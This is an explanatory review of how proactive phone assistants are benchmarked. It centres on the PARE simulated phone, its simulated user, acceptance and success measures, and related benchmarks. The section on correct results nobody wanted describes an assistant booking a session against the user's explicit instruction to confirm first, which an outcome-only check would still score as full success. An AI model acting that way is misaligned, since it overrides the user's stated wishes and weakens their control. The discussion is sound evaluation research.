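# Evaluating proactive phone assistants in simulation: task success and user acceptance

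## What a proactive phone assistant does and how it is tested

A proactive phone assistant is a computer program that observes what a person does on their phone, infers what they need, and offers to do it before they ask. Suppose someone has left a shopping list half finished when their roommate messages to say the soap has run out. An ordinary assistant adds soap to the list only if the phone's owner tells it to. A proactive assistant, which has access to both the message and the list, infers that soap belongs on the list and offers to add it. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce PARE, a simulated phone for testing such assistants. In the paper's version of the example, the assistant adds the soap without asking, but the assistants built for the paper must ask first and can act only if the user agrees.

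They give two reasons for wanting such a thing: people do not always know what needs doing, and spelling out a request takes effort.

### Agents, episodes and rewards

The assistants in these tests are language-model agents. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a text. It becomes an agent when other software runs it in a loop. In each round, the model receives a record of what has happened so far, writes out some reasoning and picks an action. The software then carries out the action and adds the result to the record. Most actions are tool calls, which are short structured messages that name a function and fill in its inputs. For example, a call might name a function that adds an item to a list, with "soap" as the item. The software carries out the call as written, so if the model names the wrong list, the soap is added to that list.

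Researchers compare agents on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules. PARE's benchmark has 143 tasks. Each specifies a phone's contacts, emails and calendar entries, along with some events that occur during the task, such as an incoming message. One run through a task is called an episode and is divided into turns. In each turn in PARE, the phone's owner acts first. The assistant then looks around in the apps and either proposes something or waits. The main experiments allowed ten turns per episode.

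A second language model plays the phone's owner. This simulated user opens apps, reads messages and answers the assistant's proposals. It starts with a goal in plain words, such as putting a meeting with Alice on the calendar. The assistant receives only general instructions to watch and help, and it cannot see the goal. Having to act without seeing everything that matters is called partial observation. The assistant must infer the goal from what it can see, including the user's actions in the apps and the full text of incoming mail. The message and the unfinished list make soap a likely guess, but the phone would not show whether the owner had already bought some with cash.

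A reward is a number that scores what an agent did. Developers can use rewards to rank agents or to train them by adjusting the model so that actions with higher rewards become more likely. A terminal reward is given once, at the end of the episode. PARE's terminal reward is 1 if the final state of the apps fulfils the user's goal and 0 if it does not. A per-step reward is given at every turn. PARE's per-step reward depends on the user's answer: +1 for an accepted proposal, −1 for a rejected one, and 0 on all other turns. For example, suppose the assistant first offers to write back to the roommate, and the user rejects the proposal. It then offers to add soap, the user accepts, and the assistant adds it. The per-step rewards are −1 for the first proposal, +1 for the second, and 0 on all other turns, and the terminal reward is 1.

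Nathani and colleagues report two measures, both calculated from these events. The acceptance rate is the share of proposals that the user accepts, which is one out of two here. Task success is the share of goals that the final state fulfils, which is one out of one here. They used both measures only to evaluate assistants and left training assistants on them to future work.

### Why tests for obedient agents fall short

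In *HALO*, Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a field moving from explicit requests to unstated needs. Their examples of tests that start from a request are WebArena, where agents carry out tasks on websites, and τ-bench, where agents serve simulated customers. The instruction in such a test defines what counts as a correct result and shows that somebody wanted the work done.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. Without an instruction, the evaluator has to judge separately whether the need was real and whether the assistant did the work properly. The paper points out that an agent can fail on either count, by pursuing work the user does not value or by spotting a real need and delivering a poor result.

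A user's request usually also settles what the assistant is permitted to do, but a proactive assistant acts without one. In an example from Pei and colleagues, a calendar entry for a coming trip may prompt the assistant to check a database for the supplies the trip requires and a file for authorization to buy them. The assistant can find enough to justify a reminder but not enough to permit a purchase.

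Skill at following explicit instructions only partly carries over to proactive tasks. *KnowU-Bench* (2026) tests agents on emulated Android phones with 42 general tasks, 86 that depend on the user's preferences and 64 proactive ones. Agents that excelled at explicit tasks fell below 50% when they had to infer preferences from vague instructions or judge whether to step in, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the strongest models tested. However, this figure combines the two difficulties, and only judging whether to step in concerns taking the initiative.

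Nathani and colleagues argue that only interaction can test a proactive assistant faithfully, because what a user does depends on what the assistant does. A simpler test would score an assistant's suggestions against recordings of people using their phones, but the recordings don't show what those people would have done after a suggestion. For example, the owner in a recording might open the list after three minutes and type "soap". If an assistant had offered to add it after two minutes, the owner might have said yes and moved on to something else.

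That claim is somewhat stronger than the argument supports. Pei and colleagues replay a fixed series of events up to a checkpoint, collect one response from the assistant and have a human expert judge it. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models this way. The method cannot show what happens after an offer, but it uses human judgement where PARE uses a language model's, which is a big advantage in assessing whether the offer was welcome.

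### Four ways a proposal can end

Two questions with two possible answers each give four outcomes for any proposal that gets a clear reply.

| Outcome | In the soap case | Effect on the two measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and done | The user says yes and soap appears on the list | Acceptance rises; the goal is met |
| Accepted and botched | The user says yes and the assistant adds soap to an old list | Acceptance rises; the goal is missed unless the user repairs the damage |
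| Refused though useful | The user needs soap but is busy, and says no | Acceptance falls; the goal is missed unless the user adds soap by hand |
| Refused and useless | The user has already bought soap, and says no | Acceptance falls; task success stays as it was |

Small models seem to fail at many of the tasks users accept. PARE's simulated user accepted 63.7% of the proposals from Qwen 3 4B, a model small enough that it might run on the phone itself, but only 18.5% of the model's runs succeeded. Nathani and colleagues take this as a sign that small models have more trouble carrying out a task than guessing what the user wants. However, subtracting one percentage from the other doesn't give the failure rate for accepted tasks, because the first is a share of proposals and the second is a share of runs. A user can also accept a proposal that covers only part of the goal.

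Refusals are harder to sort, because the assistant does no work after a no and nobody sees how the work would have turned out. A refusal counts equally against the assistant whether or not the offer was useful. Human judges can tell useful refused offers from useless ones to some extent. Pei and colleagues' annotators rejected 3,575 of the 8,000 responses and marked 61.2% of those as premature, excessive or both. An offer that comes too early may still concern a real need. In a scenario-based study with 30 participants, Oh and colleagues found that people often turned down help that competed with what they were doing, but accepted help scheduled for their time away from work, even when the result needed correcting. Refusals of useful offers are therefore probably not rare.

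A task can also succeed without the assistant, because PARE's definition of success counts the actions of user and assistant together. An owner who refuses the offer and types "soap" has still reached the goal.

The table does not cover cases where the assistant stays silent, rightly or wrongly. It also leaves out deferrals, where the user leaves a proposal unanswered and keeps looking for information, for instance by opening the roommate's message to read it in full. A deferral often means that the assistant made the proposal too soon.

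### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a proactive assistant is older than language models. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Laboratory, set it out in *Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (Communications of the ACM, July 1994). People then used computers by direct manipulation, so nothing happened until they pointed at something on the screen. Maes wanted programs to behave more like a personal assistant, watching the user work and gradually taking over tasks. She saw two problems, which Brandeis University's lecture notes *Agents* quote from the article. The first was competence, meaning how an agent learns when to help, what to help with and how to help. The second was trust, meaning how to make sure users feel comfortable delegating tasks to an agent.

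The year before, *Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) had already presented prototype agents that suggested actions to the user, one for email and one for scheduling meetings. Each agent stored the situations it observed and what the user did in them. In a new situation, it found the most similar stored ones, predicted the user's next action and computed its confidence in that prediction. If its confidence was above a "tell-me" threshold, the agent made a suggestion, which the user could accept or ignore. If its confidence was above a higher "do-it" threshold, it acted without asking. Users set both thresholds for each kind of action, so they could require more confidence for actions that were hard to reverse. In a later interview with Edge, Maes imagined a monitor that detects when milk is running out and reminds its owner near the supermarket, an example very close to the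 soap case.

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who had coined the term "direct manipulation", was the best-known critic. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates he and Maes held at two conferences that year. Shneiderman argued that people need to predict what a system will do and feel in control of it, because only then will they take responsibility for the outcome. He thought that talk of intelligent agents hides who is responsible. Maes replied that overloaded people have to delegate, as most already do with car repairs, and that they can give up control over the details without giving up all control. By the end, their positions had moved closer. Maes called the two approaches complementary and said that users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman allowed that adaptive methods might work well underneath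 an interface that stays predictable.

Two remarks from the debate matter for testing. Maes said she had picked tasks where a mistake, such as suggesting the wrong web page, does little harm, because an agent that is always right would be very hard to build. Mistakes matter more when an assistant can send messages or order a taxi. Shneiderman called for studies of real users doing realistic tasks, and treated their satisfaction as a secondary measure. Some people who test proactive assistants today would not treat satisfaction as secondary.

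### Four positions on what to measure

One approach is to judge an assistant by completed goals, as in the older benchmarks. The score depends on the state of the apps at the end, so an appealing offer earns no credit if it leads to nothing.

Others would judge a proactive assistant by whether users accept its proposals. The user has not asked for the work, so their acceptance is the nearest substitute for a request. ProactiveBench, an earlier benchmark that Pei and colleagues discuss, scores proposals with a model trained on people's decisions to accept or reject them.

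Nathani and colleagues report task success and user acceptance separately, and say the assistant should aim to raise both together. The argument for this is that user acceptance misses tasks the assistant botches, while task success misses offers the user didn't want.

A fourth group of researchers considers task success and user acceptance too narrow even together, and would also score silence, timing and trust. Oh and colleagues argue that existing measures of success can conflate an agent's ability with the user's willingness to accept its help. In Pei and colleagues' work, annotators gave credit for doing nothing whenever help was unwarranted, which neither an acceptance rate nor a count of completed goals rewards directly.

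On a simulated phone like PARE's, the assistant may act only after the user says yes, and a language model answers for the user. All four positions therefore depend to some degree on that model's answers.

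## How the PARE simulated phone runs an episode

PARE's phone has nine everyday apps: Apartment (for housing listings), Cab, Calendar, Contacts, Email, Messaging, Note, Reminder and Shopping. It also has a home screen for moving between apps, a file store, and a channel that carries the assistant's proposals to the user and the user's answers back. The user and the assistant both operate the phone through tool calls, which return text and no images.

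Eight of the nine apps run on code from Agents Research Environments, Meta's platform for building simulated worlds, presented in *ARE* (2025). The ninth, a note app, is new. Meta's documentation defines an app as a coherent set of functions for working with a data source. An email app, for example, has functions for sending and deleting emails and a database that holds them. The apps keep track of every change, so the same call can return different results at different times, as when an email arrives between two requests for the inbox.

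### Screens for the user, direct calls for the assistant

For the user, Nathani and colleagues turned each app into a finite state machine. This is a system that is always in exactly one of a fixed set of states. Each state allows certain actions, and each action either keeps the machine where it is or moves it to another state. In PARE the states are screens. The shopping app has six and the messaging app only two. The email app has three, and its main actions connect them like this:

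| Current screen | Action | Next screen |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Search, or switch folder | Mailbox |
| Mailbox | Open an email | Email |
| Mailbox | Start a new message | Compose |
| Email | Start a reply | Compose |
| Compose | Set the recipients, subject or text, or attach a file | Compose |
| Compose | Send, save as a draft, or discard | The previous screen |

From the home screen, the user needs at least five calls to email the roommate about the soap: open the email app, start a message, set the recipient, write the text and send. The assistant can do this with one call that contains the recipient and the text. It can also read from any app, regardless of which one the user has open.

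Nathani and colleagues argue that realistic user simulation is infeasible when the user has the same flat list of functions as the assistant. That is too strong for a simulated user who only has to talk, like the customers in τ-bench, but a proactive assistant has little information besides events and the user's actions. If the user could send an email in one call, the assistant would see nothing until the email was sent. When the user has to go through screens instead, the assistant first sees them open the app and then start a message, and it has a few turns to work out what the message is for. The screens also limit what the user knows. A user who is writing an email has to leave the email app to check the calendar.

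The PARE paper also defends using tool calls instead of screen images as a natural privacy boundary, because the assistant learns which actions the user took and not everything on the screen. That boundary is weak, since the assistant can read every email and message on the phone. For this reason, the paper recommends running such assistants on the phone itself. It also acknowledges that PARE does not test whether an assistant can interpret a screen, which many real assistants would have to do.

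### What each side can see

When an email arrives, the user gets a notification with only the sender and subject line, while the assistant gets the full text. The assistant therefore often has more information about the latest event than the user does. If it makes an offer straight away, the user has to decide based on an email they have not read. The offer has a better chance of being accepted if the assistant waits a turn or two, until the user has opened the email.

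The user sees notifications, the current screen, the actions that screen allows and any proposal waiting for an answer. The assistant sees each action the user takes and each answer to a proposal.

Formally, the authors describe PARE as a Stackelberg game with partial observation. Heinrich von Stackelberg was an economist who in 1934 analysed markets where one firm moves first and others respond. In PARE, the user moves first. Let *s* be the state of the phone and *a* the user's latest action. The user's observation is then a function of *s* alone, while the assistant's is a function of both *s* and *a*. The state *s* has four parts:

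- the screen that is open in the current app
- which app is in the foreground
- the data in all the apps, such as contacts and calendar entries
- a limited history of recent actions and notifications

The same actions in the same state always lead to the same new state, unless the researchers turn on random tool failures. The Stackelberg label describes little more than the order of moves. In Stackelberg's economic model, the leading firm plans around the response it expects, but the prompt for PARE's user has no instruction to plan around the assistant.

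### One turn

Each turn starts with a single tool call by the user, such as opening an email, after which the assistant can act. The assistant consists of two agents with different powers, one for observing and one for executing.

The observing agent gets up to five steps per turn. In each step it writes brief reasoning and makes one tool call. It can look things up in any app, but it has no tools that change anything. Its part of the turn ends when it chooses to wait, sends the user a proposal or runs out of steps. Under its prompt, the agent should make specific proposals and stay silent when it is unsure. According to the prompt, offering help after every action will annoy the user, but waiting too long is also a bad idea, and the agent should treat the choice as an optimization problem.

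The user takes one action per turn. If there is a proposal, the user can use that action to accept it, reject it or do something else. A user who wants to check the email a proposal is based on must therefore leave the proposal unanswered for at least one turn, but can still accept or reject it later.

The executing agent starts only if the user accepts the proposed task. It has up to ten steps and can change things in the apps. It is prompted to follow the approved task exactly, work silently, and report back only when the task is complete or turns out to be impossible. If part of the task is ambiguous, the agent should finish the clear parts before asking about the rest.

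This division enforces the rule about asking first. An observing agent that misjudges the situation can send a bad proposal, but it has no tool for deleting an email. With a single agent, the developers would have to rely on the model to follow a written rule.

In the main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini played the user. Each episode had ten turns, which gave the user ten actions in total and the observing agent up to fifty steps. This limit is tight for a cautious user, since for every assistant tested, most of the proposals the user put off were still unanswered when the episode ended.

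In these experiments, the same language model did both the observing and the executing. The intended design for real phones uses a small model on the phone that observes all the time and a larger one that starts work only after the user agrees. The paper does not evaluate this design, but the software supports it. The project's code page, *PARE*, gives an example command that pairs an observing model of 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with an executing model of 26 billion.

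### The apartment budget, from email to final check

In one PARE scenario, a user is looking for an apartment and has saved several listings. An email about the search budget arrives. The user gets a short notification and can open the mailbox to read the rest. The assistant already has the whole email and interprets it as a new limit on the monthly rent.

The observing agent then gets the saved listings from the apartment app and compares their prices with the limit. Several are too expensive, so the agent sends the user a proposal that names them and describes what the saved list will look like without them. Once the user approves, the executing agent removes the listings one by one. A final check confirms that only apartments within the limit remain.

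The user could also do this by hand, but it would be slow. Going by the published list of screens and actions, a user who starts at the home screen needs seven calls to remove the first listing:

1. open the email app
2. open the email
3. go back to the home screen
4. open the apartment app
5. open the saved listings
6. view one that costs too much
7. remove it

Each further listing takes at least two more calls, one to view it and one to remove it. With ten actions, the user could remove two listings at most. Accepting the proposal takes a single call, which replaces all the calls in the apartment app.

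### How PARE counts acceptance and success

The two rates have simple definitions:

*Acceptance rate = accepted proposals / all proposals*

*Success rate = fulfilled goals / all goals*

The first definition leaves open how to count proposals that the user puts off, but the published figures suggest that those accepted later count as accepted. When GPT-5 was the assistant, the user accepted 64.1% of its proposals immediately and put off 23.4%, then later accepted about a quarter of those. Immediate and late acceptances add up to 70.0%, and the reported acceptance rate is 70.2%. The same sum is within about a point and a half of the reported rate for five of the other six assistants. The exception is Google's small Gemma 3 4B, where the sum is 23.5% and the reported rate is 17.6%. So a proposal that never gets an answer probably lowers the acceptance rate as much as a refusal does. The per-step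 reward, by contrast, subtracts a point for a refusal and nothing for a missing answer.

Each episode is scored as a success or a failure, with no partial credit. If the assistant removes two of three expensive listings but the third is still there at the end, the episode is a failure. Nathani and colleagues ran each of the 143 scenarios four times, so each assistant's success rate is an average over 572 episodes.

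The user accepts a proposal based only on a message that describes what the assistant intends to do, before the assistant has done any of the work. If the executing agent then removes the wrong apartments, the acceptance still counts, and the user cannot withdraw it.

The success check runs after the user and the assistant have finished acting. It counts both the user's and the assistant's actions, so the assistant can get credit for things the user did alone. This effect is probably small, because only 3.0% of episodes succeeded with Gemma as the assistant, including any in which the user reached the goal without help. But Gemma's poor proposals may also have distracted the user, so a run with an assistant that always waits would measure the effect directly.

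### A user with orders to be strict

The prompt for the simulated user describes a person doing tasks on a phone while a proactive agent watches. It tells the user to compare each proposal with their goal and recent actions, and to check that the phone has the apps the proposal requires. The user should reject a proposal if it misunderstands the goal, is vague or needs a missing app. The prompt twice tells the user to be "EXTREMELY STRICT" about accepting, and it adds that a user who is unsure should reject.

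The instructions are probably worded this way because language models tend to be agreeable, and a simulated user who accepted everything would make the measure useless by giving every assistant a perfect acceptance rate. Even with these instructions, GPT-5-mini accepted more than half of the proposals from six of the seven assistants. The strictness is a design choice, and a milder prompt would probably raise all the acceptance rates. Replacing the model behind the user also changed them considerably. An acceptance rate of 70% on PARE therefore does not mean that 70% of people would say yes.

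The simulated user does not follow the prompt exactly either. The prompt never mentions putting a proposal off, and its advice for an unsure user is to reject. Yet the user put off between 15% and 29% of the proposals from those six assistants, typically to look for more information. That is arguably more sensible than rejecting them, and closer to what a person would do.

The prompts for the assistant and the simulated user also match closely. The assistant's prompt includes examples of a good proposal (offering to find a time for a meeting that Bob has requested by email) and a bad one (vaguely offering to help with Bob's email). The user's prompt instructs it to reject vague proposals. The acceptance rate therefore partly measures how well the assistant follows its own instructions about style. This is not a serious flaw, since real people also dislike vague offers, but an assistant with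 a different prompt could have a lower acceptance rate for reasons that have little to do with how well it guesses the user's needs.

A deeper problem is that the user judges a proposal mainly by whether it matches a goal they already have. Yet one reason the paper gives for building proactive assistants is that people do not always know what needs doing. Suppose the assistant notices that the user's passport will expire before a trip and offers to add a reminder, while the user's goal is to reply to a friend. A strict user could reject the offer as unrelated to that goal. The prompt also allows proposals that relate to a notification, which is why the apartment proposal passes. The user would be less likely to accept a proposal based on a need that the assistant discovered on its own by reading old files.

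The code page lists a tool that samples decision points from recorded episodes and another that lets people annotate them on screen. Researchers can use these tools to show human judges the same proposals and compare their answers with the simulated user's.

### How the authors made the 143 scenarios

A scenario consists of the initial contents of the apps, a series of events and a final check. To save time, Nathani and colleagues had a coding agent write the 143 scenarios. They built the agent with a toolkit for Anthropic's Claude models and gave it PARE's code and a list of apps that each scenario had to use.

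The agent first described the scenario in plain words, and a language model compared the description with existing ones to avoid duplicates. Next, the agent wrote the code that fills the apps with data, such as saved apartments and their prices. Then it wrote the sequence of events, together with a correct series of actions for both the user and the assistant. Finally, it wrote the conditions for success.

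After each of the last three stages, the software ran the scenario in "oracle mode", which plays back the correct actions instead of letting the two models choose their own. If something failed, the agent received the error and tried again. Finally, a person checked whether the scenario made sense, its events were realistic and its success conditions were correct.

Oracle mode proves that a scenario has at least one solution, but not that the final check accepts every good solution. For instance, if a meeting with Alice could take place at either of two times, a check written for one would fail an assistant that picked the other. The human reviewer was responsible for catching such mistakes.

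Meta checked the tasks more thoroughly for Gaia2, the benchmark it built on its own platform. According to *ARE*, one person wrote each task and a solution, two more solved it independently, and a fourth checked that the three solutions agreed. The team also looked for tasks that no model solved, since these were often broken, and found several faulty ones this way. Some of PARE's scenarios may also be faulty and not just hard. Even Gemini 3 Flash, which solved more scenarios at least once than any other assistant, failed all four attempts at about a third of them.

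The benchmark does not seem to have changed since the paper came out in April 2026. In June 2026 the code page still listed nine apps and 143 scenarios, and the project had published no numbered releases. The only notable visible change is a new name for the part of the software that handles proposals.

### What PARE took from Meta's platform and what it added

PARE inherits much of its software from Meta's Agents Research Environments platform. The platform records everything that happens, such as an incoming email or an action by the agent, as a timestamped event. Events can depend on one another, so that a friend replies only after the agent has written. A notification policy determines which events the agent is notified of. PARE also inherits the platform's scenarios, scripted correct actions, and basic loop of reasoning and tool calls.

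PARE can make the phone less reliable in two ways. It can make tool calls fail at random, and the experiments tested failure rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. It can also send irrelevant notifications, such as advertising emails, at random moments, and the experiments tested average rates of two, four and six per minute.

The main difference is that the assistant in PARE gets no request, whereas a scenario on Meta's platform typically opens with one. In one example from Meta's platform, the user asks the agent to get the family's streaming password from their mother and forward it to their father as soon as it arrives. The agent asks by chat message, but the mother replies by email, and the agent has to notice the email. This takes some initiative, but the user has already said what they want. For PARE, Nathani and colleagues added a user who pursues a goal on the phone, the screens this user moves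 through, the exchange of proposals and answers, and the division of the assistant into two agents.

PARE also judges success differently from Meta's checker, which compares the agent's changes with those in the scripted solution. Meta's checker requires an exact match for some details, such as which email the agent replied to, and uses a language model to compare free text. It agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 recorded runs. But it assumes that the agent does all the work. In PARE, the user may do part of it, so a checker that counted only the assistant's changes would mark a task they completed together as a failure. PARE instead checks the phone's final state, which avoids this problem but ignores how the phone reached that state. An assistant that deletes the wrong apartment and then restores it can still pass, whereas Meta's checker would detect the extra changes.

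PARE drops the original platform's time pressure. In Meta's simulation, as *Gaia2* (2026) explains, the clock keeps running while the agent thinks, so new events can occur before it has finished. This puts slow models at a big disadvantage. In tests Meta published in 2025, GPT-5 failed every scenario with tight timing when it was set to reason at length. It solved 34.4% of these scenarios when the testers counted each action as one second, however long the model took.

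In PARE, the user and the assistant take turns. The simulated user does nothing until the assistant has finished its steps, although the assistant's prompt describes the user as busy in the background. A slow assistant is therefore not penalized for the time it spends thinking. On a real phone, the owner might have typed "soap" before the offer appeared.

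## The case for judging by completed goals

People want an assistant to get things done, so the most direct way to judge one is by what it gets done. If the phone's owner accepts an offer to add soap to their shopping list and the assistant adds it to an old list, the owner gains nothing. They may even be worse off than with no assistant, because they go to the shop believing that soap is on their list.

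Completed goals can also be checked automatically. At the end of an episode, a program can check whether soap is on the shopping list. The program applies the same rule to every assistant, gives the same result for the same list and takes very little compute.

Supporters of this view can add that the final check does not depend on anybody's mood. The episode leading up to it depends more on the user, because PARE's assistant may act only with the user's agreement, and a stricter user gives it fewer chances. When Nathani and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the user, one assistant's success rate on the same 50 scenarios fell from 45.5% to 26.0%.

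The case also depends on how researchers check the assistant's work. They can compare its actions with a reference, have a language model judge its answer, or inspect the apps afterwards. Only inspecting the apps establishes that the assistant completed the task.

### Comparing actions with a recording

The simplest reference is a recording of a person doing the same task. For *FingerTip 20K*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 21,437 recordings across 506 apps from 95 Android users in mainland China, each of whom took part for a month. When participants wanted to do something on their phone, they could write their intention in one sentence and then do it while an app recorded their screens and taps.

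*Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) uses 103,199 steps from these recordings to test six models. At each step, the model receives the instruction, the current screenshot and the person's earlier actions, and predicts the next action. A tap is correct if its distance from the person's tap is no more than 14% of the screen's diagonal. A run of similar screens counts as a success only if every action in it is correct.

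This method is too strict in one way and too lenient in another. A model that would reach the right page through the search box fails if the person used the menu, and the next screenshot still comes from the person's route. But on a screen of 1080 by 2400 pixels, the allowed distance of 14% of the diagonal is about 370 pixels, a third of the screen's width, so a tap on a neighbouring button can pass.

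The strictness matters because people do similar things in different ways. Yang and colleagues compared recordings with similar intentions and found that the sequences of actions were less alike between age groups than within one age group or for a single person. An assistant that suits one person would score poorly against a reference based on someone else's habits.

### Having a language model judge the answer

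A language model can recognize a correct answer that differs in form from the reference. Yang and colleagues used one, DeepSeek-V3, to judge whether another model's guess about what a person wanted to do was the same as the recorded intention. The guessing model received the person's profile, the time, the type of place they were in and up to 20 of their earlier intentions. In the main test it received no screenshots.

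*FingerTip 20K* reports that the best model without special training, Qwen-QVQ-Max, guessed correctly 12.8% of the time, compared with 7.2% for GPT-4.1. Twenty people who had not contributed recordings tried 400 of the cases and got 30.3% right. Training on 16,000 of the recordings raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 3.1% to 26.0%.

The people were strangers to the phone's owner, so the human figure of 30.3% mainly shows how little can be inferred from the available information, not the most a good assistant could achieve. The trained model also had an advantage over them because it had learned from recordings of the same group of users. A real assistant would usually see the screen, which helps a lot. Every model improved when it received the first few screenshots. The phone agent in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026), built for the same recordings,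 has a prompt that describes the current screenshot as the strongest evidence.

A correct guess is still far from a completed goal. *ProactiveMobile* (Kong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) goes a step further by requiring an answer that a phone could carry out. Each of its 3,660 test items describes a moment of phone use with four kinds of information: the user's profile, the state of the device, outside circumstances such as the weather, and the user's recent behaviour. Half of the items present this behaviour as text and half as screenshots. The model must respond with a sequence of calls chosen from 63 functions, or make no suggestion.

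Most moments allow more than one sensible suggestion, so each item has one to three accepted answers. Kong and colleagues produced these by having six language models propose 30 possible intentions. Another model grouped the proposals and kept the three with the broadest support, and one of the original six translated these into function calls. Three trained annotators then reviewed each item, and at least two had to agree before it entered the benchmark. The review took four months and cost $210,000.

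Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether the model's function calls would have the same effect as one of the accepted answers. It checks the inputs too, because a model can call the right function with the wrong inputs, such as booking a train to the wrong city. Its judgments matched those of human experts 98% of the time. Gemini also helped create the test items and was tested on them, but it scored only 9.6%, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

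Two weaknesses remain. The test doesn't carry out any actions, so a booking passes even if the train is full. The accepted answers are also those that several language models converged on, so a good answer that none of them produced will probably fail.

*ProactiveMobile*, in the version published at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026, reports that a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters succeeded on 20.82% of the items, compared with 17.02% for OpenAI's o1 and 11.37% for GPT-5. The paper's February 2026 abstract gives lower figures (19.15%, 15.71% and 7.39%), but the order is the same. Before fine-tuning, the small model scored 1.61%, which supports the claim that models can learn this skill from examples.

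Scores have since risen. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (Ding, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduced PRPF, in which a very small model first decides whether to make a suggestion. A larger model, with 9 billion parameters, works out the function calls only if the small model decides to make one.

| Model or system | Text items | Screenshot items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 7B model from the CVPR paper | 26.0% | 15.6% | 20.8% |
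| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.7% | 15.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.0% | 18.4% | 33.7% |
| PRPF | 65.2% | 17.2% | 41.2% |

The jump from 20.8% to 41.2% overstates the progress, because the two figures seem to use different scoring rules. For 1,250 of the 3,660 items, the correct response is to make no suggestion. The false-alarm rates that Ding and colleagues report imply that about 830 of these are text items, or 45% of all text items. The fine-tuned 7B model correctly stayed silent on more than 90% of them. If correct silence had counted as success, its text score would have been above 40%, but the reported score is 26.0%. Only 55% of the text items call for a suggestion, so PRPF's 65.2% is possible only if correct silence does count.

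Neither score appears to include silence on the screenshot items, where PRPF leads the 7B model by only 1.6 points and GPT-5.5 beats both without special training. Understanding screenshots well enough to make a useful suggestion therefore remains difficult.

### Inspecting the phone at the end

The strongest method is to let the assistant act and then inspect the apps to see whether it achieved the goal. This accepts any route that works and rejects plans that fail in practice. AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 apps, works this way, but it gives agents explicit instructions. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (Cao, 2026) reports a 78.9% success rate on AndroidWorld. The tasks differ too much from ProactiveMobile's for a direct comparison, but the gap suggests that deciding what to do is now harder for strong models than carrying it out.

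Commercial apps rarely let a test program read their data. Yang and colleagues also tested how well agents carry out stated intentions, and had to use a physical phone because most Chinese apps do not run on emulators. People checked by hand whether the phone ended up in the right state. The best agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, succeeded in 38.5% of these tasks. Hand checks are accurate but too slow for thousands of episodes. In PARE's simulated apps, a program can do the checking because it can read all the data, but these apps are simpler than real ones.

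A final check also covers only what its author thought to check. If the program reads only the shopping list, an assistant that adds soap passes even if it also sends the roommate an embarrassing message, or adds the soap an hour after the owner has been to the shop.

A pass or fail also doesn't show which part of the work went wrong. Yan, Ding and colleagues therefore score three stages separately in *Act2Intention*: understanding what the user has been doing, predicting what they will want next, and carrying it out. Their benchmark contains 72,511 intentions, some from the phones of 90 participants and some generated by language models. Training on it improved understanding by 32 points, prediction by about 10 and execution by about 7. The scales are not identical, but a single success rate would have hidden these differences.

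### Correct results that nobody wanted

Even a perfect check of the final state can give an assistant credit for doing something the user did not want. Oh and colleagues included a case like this in their study with human participants. A user takes a language class after work, and the assistant can book a 15-minute review session and set a reminder for it. On the first day and again on the third, the user tells the assistant always to get confirmation before adding either one. If the assistant books the right session without confirmation, the calendar is still correct, so a program that checks only the calendar would give the assistant full marks even though it ignored the user's instruction.

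Supporters of the outcome view can reasonably reply that the test's author can add a condition requiring the user to confirm before the booking. This works for rules the user has stated, although the program then needs a record of the conversation as well as the calendar. It works less well for unstated preferences, because some people would be glad to find the session booked while others would want to choose the time themselves, and the calendar looks the same in both cases.

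PARE prevents the assistant from acting without permission, so the problem is milder there. An assistant that makes four useless offers before a good one still gets the same success score as one that makes only the good offer, though a user would be unlikely to consider them equally good. This is one reason *KnowU-Bench* reports how often agents rightly stay silent, or stop after a refusal, alongside their success rate.

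### Who completed the goal?

The other serious objection is that a success rate based on completed goals may not show how much the assistant contributed. PARE's success rate measures the user and the assistant together, and Nathani and colleagues report no run without an assistant for comparison. In ProactiveMobile, the assistant produces its answer alone, so any success is its own, but no user's goal is completed.

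The obvious reply is that a user with only ten actions can rarely finish alone. That depends on the goal. Removing several expensive apartments takes too many actions, but sending a message takes only four. The paper's own example of a goal, putting a meeting with Alice on the calendar after an email about it, should take eight:

1. open the email app
2. open the email
3. return to the home screen
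4. open the calendar
5. start a new event
6. enter a title
7. set the time
8. save the event

Adding Alice as an attendee would be a ninth action, so an efficient user could reach this goal without help and have one action left.

The results suggest that the simulated user seldom completes the goal alone. Only 3.0% of episodes succeeded with Gemma 3 4B as the assistant, although the user had most of its time free to work alone. Gemma made about 1.4 proposals per episode and the user answered fewer than half of them, so answering took only roughly half an action per episode. The proposals may still have led the user to read irrelevant emails. But unless that distraction was severe, the user's solo work explains little of the 42% success rate that the best assistants achieved.

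Nathani and colleagues could settle the matter by running the same scenarios with an assistant that always waits, keeping the user model and the ten turns unchanged. The assistant's contribution would then be:

*Contribution = success rate with the assistant − success rate with the waiting assistant*

An assistant with a 42% success rate would have contributed 39 points if the user alone reached 3% of the goals, but 27 if the user alone reached 15%. Four repetitions, as in the main experiments, would be enough to measure a rate of a few percent to within about two points. Running the user alone would also take little compute, because only the user needs a language model. Comparing the results scenario by scenario would show any goals that the user reaches alone but misses when an assistant interferes.

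Going through the existing recordings to see whose action completed each goal could give the assistant too little credit, though it might seem simpler than a control run. Suppose the assistant offers to schedule the meeting with Alice for Thursday at three, and the user declines and enters the meeting by hand. The user took every action that changed the calendar, but may have learned the time from the offer. The control run would capture this help, because the assistant in that run waits and never mentions Thursday.

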